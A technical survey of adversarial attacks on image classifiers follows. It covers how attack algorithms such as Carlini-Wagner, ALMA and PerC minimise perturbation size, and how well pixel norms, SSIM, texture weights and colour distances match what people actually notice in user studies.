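$$f(x') = \max\!\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; 0\Big),$$

where $Z_i$ is the model's score for class $i$ and $t$ is the wrong class that the attacker wants. The term measures how far class $t$ trails the leading class, and it is zero once $t$ has caught up. The search then minimises

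$$D(x+\delta,\, x) + c \cdot f(x+\delta) .$$

The constant $c$ sets how much weight the search gives to causing an error. In the two-pixel example, $f$ is $\max(1 + \delta_1 + \delta_2,\, 0)$. As long as $f$ is positive, the minimum lies at $-\tfrac{c}{2} M^{-1} g$. With weights 1 and 9, $c = 1.5$ gives (−0.75, −0.083), which adds up to −0.83, so the classifier is still right. At $c = 1.8$ the minimum reaches (−0.9, −0.1), and it stays there for any larger $c$.

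For a linear model, the smallest sufficient value is $c^* = 2m / (g^\top M^{-1} g)$. It depends on the image, the measure and the scale of the model's scores, so no single $c$ works in every case. Multiplying all the scores by ten, for example, divides $c^*$ by ten. Rony and colleagues cite earlier work in which the best value varied by orders of magnitude across images and models.

A $c$ that is too large does no harm to the exact solution for a linear model, but it harms a search on a network because the early steps then depend only on the slope of $f$, not on the distance, and the search can settle on a solution that is further away than necessary. On handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1 and always succeeded with $c$ above 1, but with larger changes. They therefore look for the smallest $c$ that works. In 70% of cases this gave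 a distance within 5% of the best they could find, and in 98% of cases within 30%. Finding this $c$ takes a lot of computation. When comparing versions of the method, they tried 20 values of $c$ with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps per image.

The form of $f$ also matters. They tried seven versions, and the worst produced distances about three times as large as the best. Versions based on the model's class probabilities did badly because those probabilities barely change near a clean image. One had a slope of about $2^{-20}$ there and about $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial image, so a $c$ large enough to start the search was hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end.

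The search has to keep pixel values between 0 and 1, either by clipping them or by writing each one as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$, which cannot leave that range. Each value in the result also has to be rounded to one of the 256 levels an image file can hold. Rounding can undo a very small perturbation, in which case Carlini and Wagner repair it by adjusting one pixel value at a time.

### The projection method

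The usual method for the bounded problem takes a step that increases the loss, then projects the result back to the nearest point inside the limit if it has gone outside. If the limit applies to the largest single change, projection clips each entry, so a limit of 0.25 turns (0.3, 0.4) into (0.25, 0.25). If the limit applies to length, projection shrinks the whole change, so the same limit turns (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, into (0.15, 0.20). Either operation takes almost no time, and there is no $c$ to choose. Repeating the search while halving the interval of possible limits also gives an approximate answer to the minimum-distance problem.

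A measure must meet five requirements to support both these methods and a claim about what people notice. A computer must be able to evaluate it without asking a person at every step. It must have a useful gradient, including when the change is near zero. It must be possible to enforce a bound on its value. It should be low only when people don't notice the change, and a given value should mean the same thing for different inputs.

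### Asking people to choose

Human judgement fails the requirement to work without a person at every step, mainly because estimating a gradient takes so many answers. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) avoids gradients by searching with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that draws random candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps the best few, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards them. CMA-ES requires only a choice of the best candidates, which a person can make. The person sees the original beside the candidates and picks those that look closest to it. A black square replaces any candidate that the classifier still labels as before.

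The amount of human work depends on how many numbers the search has to find. Searching over all 1,024 pixels of a 32 × 32 image took 180 rounds, in each of which a person picked two images out of four. Three rounds of picking five images out of 20 were enough when the search had only three numbers to find, for how much to darken the red, green and blue channels. Even 180 rounds produce only 720 candidates, far too few to learn how 1,024 pixels interact.

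Salamati and colleagues also checked whether people agree. Twenty participants each picked the five closest candidates for each of ten source images. On average, a participant's picks differed from the group's average choice by 0.73 of a pick, compared with about 3.6 for random picks from 20 candidates. Picks based on the sum of absolute pixel changes differed by 1.18. People clearly agreed with one another, but the pixel formula came nearly as close to the group's choice, and ten source images are too few to conclude much from the difference.

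They report that the images chosen by people look better than those found with the pixel formula, but they did not test this on independent viewers. Choosing the closest of 20 candidates also doesn't establish that it would pass unnoticed, because all 20 could be visibly altered.

In a final experiment, they attacked digit classifiers trained to resist changes of up to a set size per pixel. Their evolutionary search succeeded on 46.7% to 83.3% of digits, against 0% to 36.7% for a single-step gradient attack. The comparison is uneven because the gradient attack had to stay within the size limit used in training and the evolutionary search did not. They also counted any misclassified image that people could still read correctly as a success, so the success rates don't show that the changes were invisible.

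### A slope to follow

The number of changed pixels is easy to understand but has no useful slope. Changing a pixel by 0.001 raises the count from 0 to 1, and increasing that change to 0.5 leaves the count at 1. Carlini and Wagner get around this by repeatedly minimising the perturbation's length instead. After each run they freeze the pixel that contributes least to the error, and they stop when changing the remaining pixels can no longer fool the model.

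The largest single change has a nonzero slope for only one pixel at a time. If two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49, a gradient step reduces the larger change and may increase the other, and the next step may swap them back. Carlini and Wagner found that ordinary gradient descent gets stuck this way. They instead penalise every change above a cut-off, and lower the cut-off by 10% whenever all changes are below it. *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond $\ell_p$ Metrics* (2022) points out that several well-known general-purpose solvers accept only functions whose slope varies continuously, which excludes both the largest change and the sum of absolute changes.

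Plain length also has no gradient at zero change, where the gradient formula divides zero by zero. Squared length has a gradient there, but it is zero. A zero gradient is harmless in the penalty method because the slope of $f$ starts the search. A method that also needs a direction from the distance has to start slightly away from the original, and Laidlaw and colleagues first add a little random noise to the image.

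The percentage of people who notice a change follows a psychometric function, which is nearly flat at both ends. If a search minimised a prediction of this percentage and reached plainly visible changes, at 99% detection, making them slightly smaller would barely lower the percentage, so the search would have little to guide it back. It would be better to minimise the quantity on the curve's horizontal axis, which keeps growing with the size of the change.

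### An enforceable bound

Clipping and shrinking work because the set of allowed changes has a simple shape, but most perceptual distances have no similarly simple method. For LPIPS, a distance between two images' activations inside a neural network, Laidlaw and colleagues bisect between the original and the candidate until they reach the limit. This gives an allowed image, though not necessarily the one nearest the candidate. Alternatively, they penalise the distance only when it exceeds the limit.

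Measures defined on whole collections of pictures, such as the Fréchet distance and *SCOOTER*'s gap between average ratings, are even less suited to minimisation, because they give no limit that can be checked on a single picture.

### Ranking images and having a good minimum

Researchers usually validate a measure by checking that it ranks a fixed set of distorted images in the same order as people do. Minimising the measure is a different test, because the search looks through all possible images for a low value and can end at one that the measure wrongly scores as low, even if such errors are rare.

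For example, suppose an image has 10,000 pixels that are equally noticeable and equally influential on the classifier. A measure gives 9,900 of them the correct weight of 1 and the other 100 a weight of 0.0001. For ordinary noise, which affects all pixels, the measure is about 1% too low on every image, so it ranks images almost perfectly. But by the formula above, the perturbation that minimises this measure puts 99% of the change into the 100 underweighted pixels. Its true noticeability is about 98 times the lowest achievable, while its measured noticeability is about a hundredth of that minimum.

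GMSD, which compares the strength of local edges in two images, has a more serious fault. Its score is the standard deviation of that comparison across the image, so a large distortion that is equally bad everywhere scores zero, the same as no distortion. GMSD still has a rank correlation of 0.96 with human ratings on LIVE, a standard database of 779 distorted images, presumably because few distortions in such databases are that uniform.

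*Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020) tested 17 measures by starting from a noisy or compressed picture and minimising its distance to the original. Four measures clearly recovered the original, but many of the others produced a picture that looked worse than the starting point despite a better score. The paper attributes these failures to measures that discard information, so that quite different images can be at distance zero from each other.

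They then used eleven measures to train networks for four image-restoration tasks and had 25 people compare the results. VSI had the highest rank correlation with human ratings on another database, TID2013, at 0.89, and LPIPS had one of the lowest, at 0.67. But networks trained with LPIPS produced better pictures than those trained with VSI in three of the four tasks. MS-SSIM predicts human ratings far better than the average absolute pixel difference, but training with MS-SSIM gave no significant improvement over training with the pixel difference in any task.

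This evidence comes from restoration, where the search starts far from the original. An adversarial search starts at the original, so it may never reach a distant false minimum. Changes near the original that are more noticeable than the measure indicates are a greater danger, because the misclassification term pushes the search towards whichever changes the measure penalises least. A measure can have this problem even if it is zero only when nothing has changed, as in the 10,000-pixel example.

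### Values that mean the same for every input

Changing every value in an image by 1/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 0.11 for a 28 × 28 greyscale digit and 1.52 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. A limit of 0.5 would allow the first change and forbid the second, although both use the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. Dividing the length by the square root of the number of values removes the effect of image size, but it doesn't account for the same change being easier to see in smooth sky than in gravel.

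Comparability hardly matters when minimising the distance for a single image. Applying any increasing function to $D$, such as doubling it, does not change which perturbation has the smallest distance, although the right $c$ will change. Comparability matters when someone sets one limit for many images, reports a median distance, or claims that everything below some number is invisible. For example, a value below 1 in the colour-difference formula CIEDE2000 generally means that people cannot tell two colours apart, but the attacks that Rony and colleagues compare add up the differences over a whole image, and that threshold does not apply to the total.

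### One algorithm for several distances

Fast attacks tend to rely on the geometry of one particular distance, while the penalty method accepts almost any distance but uses most of its computation to search for $c$. Rony and colleagues designed ALMA, an attack that adjusts the penalty weight during a single search. It adapts the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique for constrained optimisation.

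Let $y$ be the amount by which the right class leads, divided by the gap between the model's highest and third-highest scores. The division removes the effect of the scores' scale. ALMA minimises $D + P(y, \rho, \mu)$, where $\mu$ takes over the role of $c$ and $\rho$ controls how sharply the penalty $P$ rises. After each step it updates the weight:

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \alpha\,\mu + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial y}, \qquad \frac{\partial P}{\partial y} = \begin{cases} \mu + 2\mu\rho y + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2 y^2 & y \ge 0 \\[2pt] \mu/(1-\rho y)^2 & y < 0 . \end{cases}$$

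With $\mu = \rho = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, a $y$ of 0.5 (the model is still right) raises $\mu$ to 1.11, and a $y$ of −0.5 (the model is wrong) lowers it to 0.94. The search thus gives more weight to causing an error until it finds one, and then more weight to the distance. If it has found no error and $y$ has barely improved over ten steps, $\rho$ rises by 20%.

The textbook method changes $\mu$ only after nearly finishing a minimisation, which would take too long here. Changing $\mu$ at every step made it spike. Averaging each new value with the previous one, weighted by $\alpha$, removed most of the spikes and, on one handwritten digit, reduced the final length from 2.13 to 1.71. ALMA also sets its initial step size so that the first step increases the distance by a chosen amount. That amount is the only setting users must adapt for a new measure.

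The table gives median distances on ImageNet photographs, averaged over three networks, with the number of gradient computations per image in brackets.

| Distance | Penalty method with a search over $c$ | Attack designed for the distance | ALMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes | 12.83 (1,883) | 7.58 (1,000) | 12.10 (1,000) |
| Length | 0.57 (7,246) | 0.34 (6,068) | 0.35 (1,000) |
| CIEDE2000 | 1.39 (5,632) | 3.42 (1,000) | 0.63 (1,000) |
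| LPIPS | 0.0207 (4,944) | 0.0579 (1,201) | 0.0113 (1,000) |

ALMA minimised length about as well as the best specialised attack, with a sixth of the computation. It did clearly worse on the sum of absolute changes, although the specialised attack for that measure failed on about 6% of images and ALMA failed on none. Rony and colleagues found errors in the CIEDE2000 attack's code that gave wrong values and gradients, so that attack is a poor benchmark. On CIFAR-10, which has smaller images, the penalty method reached a lower LPIPS distance than ALMA (0.0047 against 0.0060) but used more than six times the computation.

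The penalty method did worst on one defended digit classifier, where it fooled the model on under 3% of digits even with 90,000 steps. ALMA succeeded on every digit with 1,000 steps. Cutting ALMA to 100 steps saves time but can increase the distance, as it did on CIFAR-10, where the median LPIPS rose from 0.0060 to 0.0247.

These numbers compare algorithms, not measures. An algorithm that finds a lower LPIPS distance solves the stated problem better, but if LPIPS assigns too small a distance to some visible change, a better algorithm is also more likely to find that change.

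Later work widened the choice of distance further. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) presents a solver called PWCF that handles both standard problems for any distance that is differentiable almost everywhere, including those with corners. PWCF is not meant to beat attacks specialised for the common pixel distances. *R-LPIPS* (2023) keeps the optimisation methods of Laidlaw and colleagues but replaces LPIPS, which small perturbations can fool, with a version trained to resist adversarial images.

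The experiments with PWCF also showed that the loss, the distance and the solver together affect how many pixels the perturbation changes. Two groups that minimise the same distance with different losses or solvers can therefore produce perturbations that look different, one changing a few scattered pixels and the other making small changes across the image.

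## Pixel norms and colour distances for image classification

Most attacks on image classifiers measure a change with an Lp norm, which uses only the changes to the individual pixel values. For a change $\delta$ with $n$ entries, *Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives the general formula as

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^n |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p} .$$

With $p = 1$ this is the sum of the absolute changes, and with $p = 2$ it is the ordinary length. As $p$ grows, the largest entry dominates the sum, so L∞ is simply the largest single change. L0 is the number of values that change at all. (It is not strictly a norm, because doubling a change does not double the count.)

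Suppose the four pixels of a tiny grey image change by 0.03, −0.04, 0 and 0.12. Three pixels change, so L0 is 3. L1 is 0.03 + 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.19. L2 is the square root of 0.0009 + 0.0016 + 0.0144, which is 0.13. L∞ is 0.12. The table compares this change with two others of the same length.

| Change to the four pixels | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03, −0.04, 0, 0.12 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
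| 0.13, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.065, 0.065, 0.065, 0.065 | 4 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.065 |

The single bright dot is the smallest of the three changes under L0 and L1, while the uniform brightening is the smallest under L∞. All four norms stay the same if the pixel changes are rearranged or applied to a different image, so they cannot reflect whether a change falls on sky or gravel, or whether it forms a line or scattered specks.

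### Why the norms became standard

The best small step against a model is easy to work out under each norm. Under an L∞ limit, the attacker moves every value by the full limit in the direction that increases the model's loss. Under an L2 limit, the attacker follows the gradient. Under an L1 limit, the attacker puts the whole change into the value with the largest gradient entry until that value reaches its minimum or maximum, then moves to the value with the next largest entry. *EAD* (2017) encourages such sparse changes by adding an L1 term to the squared L2 norm that earlier attacks minimised.

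Projection is also exact and fast. For L∞, it clips each entry, and for L2, it shrinks the whole change by one factor. For L1, it subtracts the same amount from the size of every entry, stopping at zero, until the total meets the limit. With a limit of 0.4, the amount subtracted is 0.1, and the change (0.05, 0.5) becomes (0, 0.4).

The norms also allow proofs. Suppose the right class of a linear classifier leads by $m$ and the lead has gradient $g$. The smallest change that removes the lead has size

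$$\|\delta\|_p = \frac{m}{\|g\|_q}, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1 .$$

For the classifier of 3s and 7s in the first section, which had 784 weights of size 0.05 and a score of 1.2, this gives a distance of 0.031 in L∞, 0.86 in L2 and 24 in L1 (again ignoring pixels that are already black or white). Any smaller change provably does not change the answer. A similar argument works for a deep network if the gradient's $q$-norm provably never exceeds some number $K$ near the image, because the lead then cannot fall faster than $K$ per unit of distance. Carlini and Wagner point out that such proofs give a lower bound on a network's robustness and attacks give an upper bound, and that proofs are much harder to obtain.

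A norm and a limit completely specify a threat model, so two groups can compare defences without sharing human data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) already identified a leading attack for each of the L1, L2 and L∞ norms.

None of this has to do with eyesight, and the arguments that do are weak. Goodfellow and colleagues justified L∞ on the grounds that digital devices round away very small changes. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) calls this a reasonable but arbitrary choice, since what people see also depends on how many pixels change. The rounding argument also covers only changes smaller than one step in an image file's pixel values, whereas many experiments allow changes of 8 or 16 steps. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found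 that 27 used pixel norms. About half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match perception, and the rest gave no reason.

Limits for different norms cannot be converted into one another. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election security experts looked at printed examples and voted on how much noise was still imperceptible. They settled on 16/255 for L∞, 2 for L2 and 20 for L1. These limits apply to that kind of image in print and would have to be set again for a photograph on a screen.

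### Small norms and similar pictures

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that a small Lp distance between two images is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to look alike.

They take the first half from earlier work. A simple example shows why it holds. In a picture of black and white stripes one pixel wide, moving everything sideways by one pixel changes every value by the maximum amount. All four norms then reach their maximum, though both pictures show the same stripes.

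Sharif and colleagues ran online user studies on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They showed people changed images whose distance from the original was below the limits other researchers commonly used. Participants often labelled the changed image as a different digit or object from the original.

Figures in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) make this less surprising. If we exclude the 1s, because many of them look like 7s, the two MNIST images of different digits with the fewest differing pixels are a 3 and a 7, which differ in only 63 of 784 pixels. The closest pair by L1 distance is a 7 and a 9. The table compares these pairs with a digit whose pixels have all moved 0.25 towards mid-grey, which looks washed out but is still easy to read.

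| Pair of images | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 3 and a 7 | 63 | 35.0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
| A 7 and a 9 | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
| A digit and its washed-out copy | 784 | 196 | 7.0 | 0.25 |

The washed-out copy is further from its original in L0, L1 and L2 than one digit is from another, so any limit on these norms that allows the copy also allows a change of digit. Only in L∞ is the copy correctly measured as closer, though Goodfellow notes that L0 and L1 can do better than L∞ in other examples.

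The user studies count a change against the norm only if people see a different object. This strengthens the evidence that the limits were too loose, because someone comparing a 3 with an altered version that looks like a 7 would surely notice the change. But the studies provide little evidence about smaller limits, at which people would still name the same object. Sen and colleagues similarly argue that people can notice a change to a normal-sized picture long before it alters what they think the picture shows. They also criticise the earlier studies for testing only L0, L2 and L∞, at limits fixed in advance.

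### Finding the just noticeable change

Sen and colleagues let participants set the limits themselves instead of fixing them in advance. Each participant saw a 299-by-299-pixel photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change to it in small steps. They could reverse the steps to check, and submitted the picture once it looked just noticeably different from the original. The researchers recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks.

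If people judged changes by some Lp norm, every change to a given photograph would become noticeable at the same value of that norm. Most of the changes were designed to test all values of $p$ at once. Each altered $s$ chosen pixel values by the same amount $a$, always towards the middle of the brightness range, which gives a norm of $a\,s^{1/p}$. Two changes that alter the same number of pixel values should therefore become noticeable at the same $a$, whatever $p$ is.

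Changes to the red values of 288 random pixels in the cat picture became noticeable at a median of 62 levels out of 255, but changes to 288 red values around the cat's eyes became noticeable at 37. In the panda picture, the threshold was 57.5 levels for 288 scattered red values and 31 for all three colours of 96 scattered pixels, which also makes 288 values. No choice of $p$ in the $L_p$ norm can explain either difference.

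The table shows the panda medians converted into four norms. The last row gives the largest value in each column divided by the smallest, which would be 1 for a norm that fitted perfectly.

| Change to the panda picture | Values changed | L∞ (median) | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red only, scattered pixels | 288 | 57.5 | 16,560 | 976 | 380 |
| All colours, scattered pixels | 288 | 31 | 8,928 | 526 | 205 |
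| All colours, central square | 30,603 | 6 | 183,618 | 1,050 | 188 |
| All colours, whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 | 2,547,929 | 4,920 | 613 |
| Largest ÷ smallest | | 9.6 | 285 | 9.4 | 3.3 |

L3 fits these four changes best, and it also did best in Sen and colleagues' comparison, which used all ten kinds of change and a different measure. Under L3, altering eight times as many values halves the amount by which each can change unnoticed. Under L1 that amount falls to an eighth, and under L∞ it stays the same. L3 is still off by a factor of three, and like every other norm it puts the last two changes in the wrong order. People noticed the central square sooner than a change to the whole picture, probably because the square had a visible border.

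Two of the ten changes came from real attacks, and people were very sensitive to them. In the macaw picture, the noise from one attack became noticeable at an L2 norm of about 1,049, or roughly 2 levels per value, while the change to the whole picture became noticeable at 4,402, or 8.5 levels per value. Noise that changes neighbouring pixels in different directions is evidently easier to see than a smooth shift of the same size.

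Sen and colleagues tested three other measures: the structural similarity index described below, the earth mover's distance (the least total amount brightness values must move to turn one image's histogram into the other's), and distances between activations in the last hidden layer of a neural network. Statistical tests rejected all of them as exact models of what people notice. With enough participants, researchers could reject almost any formula this way, so the size of the misfit is more informative. The network distance fit particularly badly. For the macaw, just noticeable images had a median network distance of 1.8 when the change was scattered red dots and 13.6 when it came from an attack, which is designed to disturb those activations.

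The numbers probably depend on the procedure. Each key press replaced the picture in place, which may have made small changes visible as a flicker. Participants also knew that a change was coming and decided when to stop, so a cautious person would have submitted a larger change than an eager one with the same eyesight. But these effects should apply similarly to all the changes, so they would not easily explain why the threshold was 37 levels for eyes and 62 for scattered dots.

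### The same L1 norm in two patterns

For the classifier of 3s and 7s, an L1 norm of 24 could mean that 24 pixels go from black to white or that all 784 change by 0.031. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat measured how much freedom real attacks have to concentrate or spread out their changes in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (October 2026). They capped the change to any single value in three L1 attacks, while keeping the limit on the total.

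On undefended networks, the attacks worked almost as well without large changes. Across 18 combinations of attack, network and image collection, a cap of 32/255 or lower preserved a median of 97% of the original success rate and reduced the largest change by a median of 80%. The attack has to apply the cap during its search. One attack succeeded on 92% of images when it did so, but on only 4% when an uncapped perturbation was reduced to fit the cap afterwards.

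Because a capped attack might use less of its allowance, Shirian and colleagues also reran the uncapped attack on each image with exactly the total change that the capped one had used. For one attack on ImageNet photographs, the median largest change was 117 levels without the cap and 4 with it. They also calculated an effective number of changed values, $\|\delta\|_1^2 / \|\delta\|_2^2$, which equals the actual number when all the changes are the same size. It rose from 215 without the cap to 1,770 with it. The L1 norm alone would not distinguish the two sets of perturbations.

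The study cannot establish which pattern is easier to see, because it measured learned distances and had no human viewers. For the same attack, the median LPIPS distance, which compares images inside a neural network, fell from 0.0155 to 0.0049 under the cap. That comparison fixed the allowance but not the total used, so some of the drop could come from smaller totals. Shirian and colleagues state that these results do not establish that people cannot see the perturbations.

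The panda data suggest that a cap of 4 levels could well make a visible difference. With that cap and an L1 limit of 20, the L3 norm cannot exceed about 43 in the units of the table above, far below the 188 at which people first noticed a change. An uncapped perturbation with a peak of 117 levels has an L3 norm between 117 and about 410, which overlaps with the noticeable range. This is a rough guess because the thresholds come from other pictures of a different size, and only a test with people would settle it.

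The result does not hold for every network. On networks trained to resist L∞ perturbations, one of the attacks lost more than 5% of its success under every cap tried.

### A limit small enough to be safe

Defenders of pixel norms can accept all of this and still argue that a norm is useful if its limit is so tight that nobody notices any change within it. The norm then doesn't have to rank changes correctly, as long as it picks out some of the changes people don't notice. An attack that succeeds within the limit proves that the model fails on changes people cannot see.

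This argument works at the smallest perturbation limits. The bird classifier that Redgrave and Czajka attacked failed on almost every photograph after changes of at most 1/255, which people were poor at spotting. We can conclude that this network is fragile without a better measure of noticeability.

The evidence that changes go unnoticed is weaker at the limits researchers more often use. In the panda experiment, noise from the fast gradient sign method, which changes every value by the same amount, became noticeable at a median of about 4 levels, half the common limit of 8/255. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* reports that volunteers did about as well as guessing at 4/255, which seems to support that limit. But one of the three permitted answers was that the two pictures were the same, although every pair contained an altered one. Someone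 who saw no difference could give that answer every time and score 0%, so the result counts as chance only if people who saw nothing picked among the three answers at random.

Some recent papers no longer claim that perturbations at 8/255 are invisible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) calls its perturbations at that limit small but not strictly imperceptible. Their average LPIPS distance was 0.067, compared with 0.006 for re-saving the image as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, uses limits from 8/255 to 32/255 and also avoids calling its perturbations imperceptible.

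Perturbations with the same limit can also differ in how visible they are. In their 2026 study, Zhao and colleagues had people compare four attacks, all with an L∞ limit of 16/255, and participants picked out one far more often than the others.

A successful attack inside a tight limit shows that a model is vulnerable to unnoticed changes. But a proof that no such attack exists does not show that the model is safe from all unnoticed changes, because many of them lie outside the limit. For example, a smooth shift of 8 levels can be less visible than noise of 4 levels. Defending a model against everything people overlook requires a measure that covers those changes too.

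### Structural similarity

The best-known attempt to build some knowledge of vision into a formula is the structural similarity index (SSIM). It slides a small window over both images and compares what it finds. Let $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ be the average brightness in the window, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ the standard deviations, and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance, which is high when the two patches vary together. In its usual form,

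$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2 + C_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{xy} + C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2 + C_2} .$$

The first factor compares brightness, and the second combines contrast and structure. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that keep the fractions stable, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for brightness between 0 and 1. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows. Identical images score 1, so an attack would minimise 1 − SSIM.

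*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) connects the formula to two facts about vision. Unless the window is very dark, the first factor depends almost entirely on the relative change in brightness, in line with Weber's law. Similarly, the formula responds to the relative change in contrast, which gives it a form of masking, the effect where existing detail makes added detail harder to see.

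For example, suppose independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 leaves the average brightness unchanged. In a flat window, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_{xy}$ are 0 and $\sigma_y^2$ is 0.0009, so SSIM is 0.0009 / 0.0018 = 0.5. In a textured window with a standard deviation of 0.2, SSIM is 0.0809 / 0.0818, or about 0.99. The noise has the same Lp norms in both windows.

*Understanding SSIM* (2020) warns that SSIM can give invalid results and that using it to train a network can push training in the wrong direction. The first factor is one likely cause. If a flat black patch becomes 5% grey, SSIM falls from 1 to 0.04, though both may look black on an ordinary screen. The same step from 50% to 55% grey gives an SSIM of 0.995. Relative change is a poor measure of visibility near black, where Weber's law also fails.

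Another weakness of the basic SSIM index is that it compares only brightness. A search could exploit this by changing colours without changing any pixel's brightness, which would leave the score unaffected. A good SSIM score is also weak evidence of whether a picture looks suspicious when seen alone, since *SCOOTER* found that none of its 15 automatic measures closely tracked ratings of this.

### Hiding changes in texture

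Some attacks use masking directly by giving each pixel a weight that depends on its surroundings. In *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018) define a pixel's sensitivity as one divided by the standard deviation of the pixel and its eight neighbours. Their distance is the sum of each pixel's change multiplied by its sensitivity. If the standard deviation is 0.005 in a patch of sky and 0.1 in tree bark, changing one pixel by 0.02 adds 4 to the distance if the pixel is in the sky and 0.2 if it is in the bark.

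The attack repeatedly picks the 20 pixels whose change most favours the wrong class relative to their sensitivity, and changes each by 0.01. On CIFAR-10 the average distance was 52, against 92 for an attack that ignores texture and changes a few pixels to their extreme values. But the attack minimises this distance, so it should do well on it, and the result doesn't show that people find the changes harder to see. The evidence on visibility comes from example images that Luo and colleagues judged themselves. The weight is infinite in a perfectly flat area, such as the black background of an MNIST digit, so any practical version needs to set a minimum standard deviation.

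In *Towards Imperceptible Query-limited Adversarial Attacks with Perceptual Feature Fidelity Loss*, Quan, Guo and Srivastava (2021) consider local variance too crude, partly because it cannot distinguish an edge from a texture. The outline of a roof against the sky has high variance, but stray marks beside it are easy to see. They use a filter that responds to directional detail, and classify a pixel as smooth where the response is weak, as texture where strong responses are dense, and as an edge where strong responses are sparse. Each category has its own weight, and the measure is the squared length of the weighted change, which is one of the quadratic distances from the previous section.

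They illustrate the point with two noisy copies of one picture. The noise has the same power in both, about 27 levels per value on average. It is plainly visible in the copy where it is spread at random, but hard to see in the one where it follows the picture's detail.

They tested the measure on attacks that use only a model's final answers and have a limited number of tries, which tends to leave large perturbations. After 12,000 tries with one such attack, minimising their measure gave slightly stronger noise but an SSIM of 0.80, compared with 0.55 when minimising plain length. SSIM is a more independent check than the measure's own value, but it also discounts changes in texture, so the two measures share an assumption.

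*IAP* (2025) did test people. It accounts for noticeability in both placing and designing adversarial patches, which are changes confined to one small area of an image. Its 28 participants saw each altered image beside the original and could answer that both looked clean. They identified the altered image in 4.2% of cases, compared with 94.5% for a baseline method. All had a background in machine learning and most knew about adversarial examples, so inexperience does not explain the low figure.

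### Colour difference

Smooth areas have no texture to hide a perturbation, but colour can sometimes hide it. In *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019) add identical random noise of up to 15 levels to either the green or the blue channel of a plain bright green patch. The noise is visible in the green channel but not in the blue, even though every Lp norm is the same.

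They measure such differences with CIEDE2000, a standard formula based on large studies of how people compare colours. It first converts each pixel to lightness $L'$, chroma $C'$ (how vivid the colour is) and hue $H'$. The difference between two colours is then

$$\Delta E_{00} = \sqrt{\Big(\frac{\Delta L'}{k_L S_L}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{\Delta C'}{k_C S_C}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{\Delta H'}{k_H S_H}\Big)^2 + R_T\,\frac{\Delta C'}{k_C S_C}\,\frac{\Delta H'}{k_H S_H}} .$$

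The $k$ factors are normally 1. The $S$ factors reduce the weight of a difference where people are less sensitive to it, and $R_T$ corrects for an interaction between chroma and hue. For example, $S_C$ is 1 for a pure grey and 5.5 for a colour with a chroma of 100, so a given change in vividness counts much less in a colour that is already vivid.

Zhao, Liu and Larson calculate $\Delta E_{00}$ for every pixel and take the L2 norm of the results as the distance for the whole image. Their first attack, PerC-C&W, uses this distance in the penalty method in place of the perturbation's length. Their second, PerC-AL, avoids the search for a penalty weight by alternating between two kinds of step. It moves the image towards the wrong class when the classifier is right and reduces the colour distance when the classifier is wrong, so the image crosses back and forth over the decision boundary. The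 attack rounds each result to valid pixel values and keeps the misclassified image with the smallest distance.

The table gives averages for 1,000 photographs, each with an assigned wrong class, at each method's largest search budget. Every attack succeeded on every photograph. The last column gives the colour distance as a root-mean-square value over the 89,401 pixels.

| Attack | What it minimises | L2 | L∞ (levels) | Colour distance | $\Delta E_{00}$ per pixel |
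|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | L∞ | 2.51 | 1.59 | 318.0 | 1.06 |
| C&W | L2 | 0.92 | 8.45 | 114.4 | 0.38 |
| DDN | L2 | 0.82 | 7.62 | 111.7 | 0.37 |
| PerC-C&W | colour distance | 1.22 | 15.57 | 67.8 | 0.23 |
| PerC-AL | colour distance | 1.13 | 17.04 | 57.1 | 0.19 |

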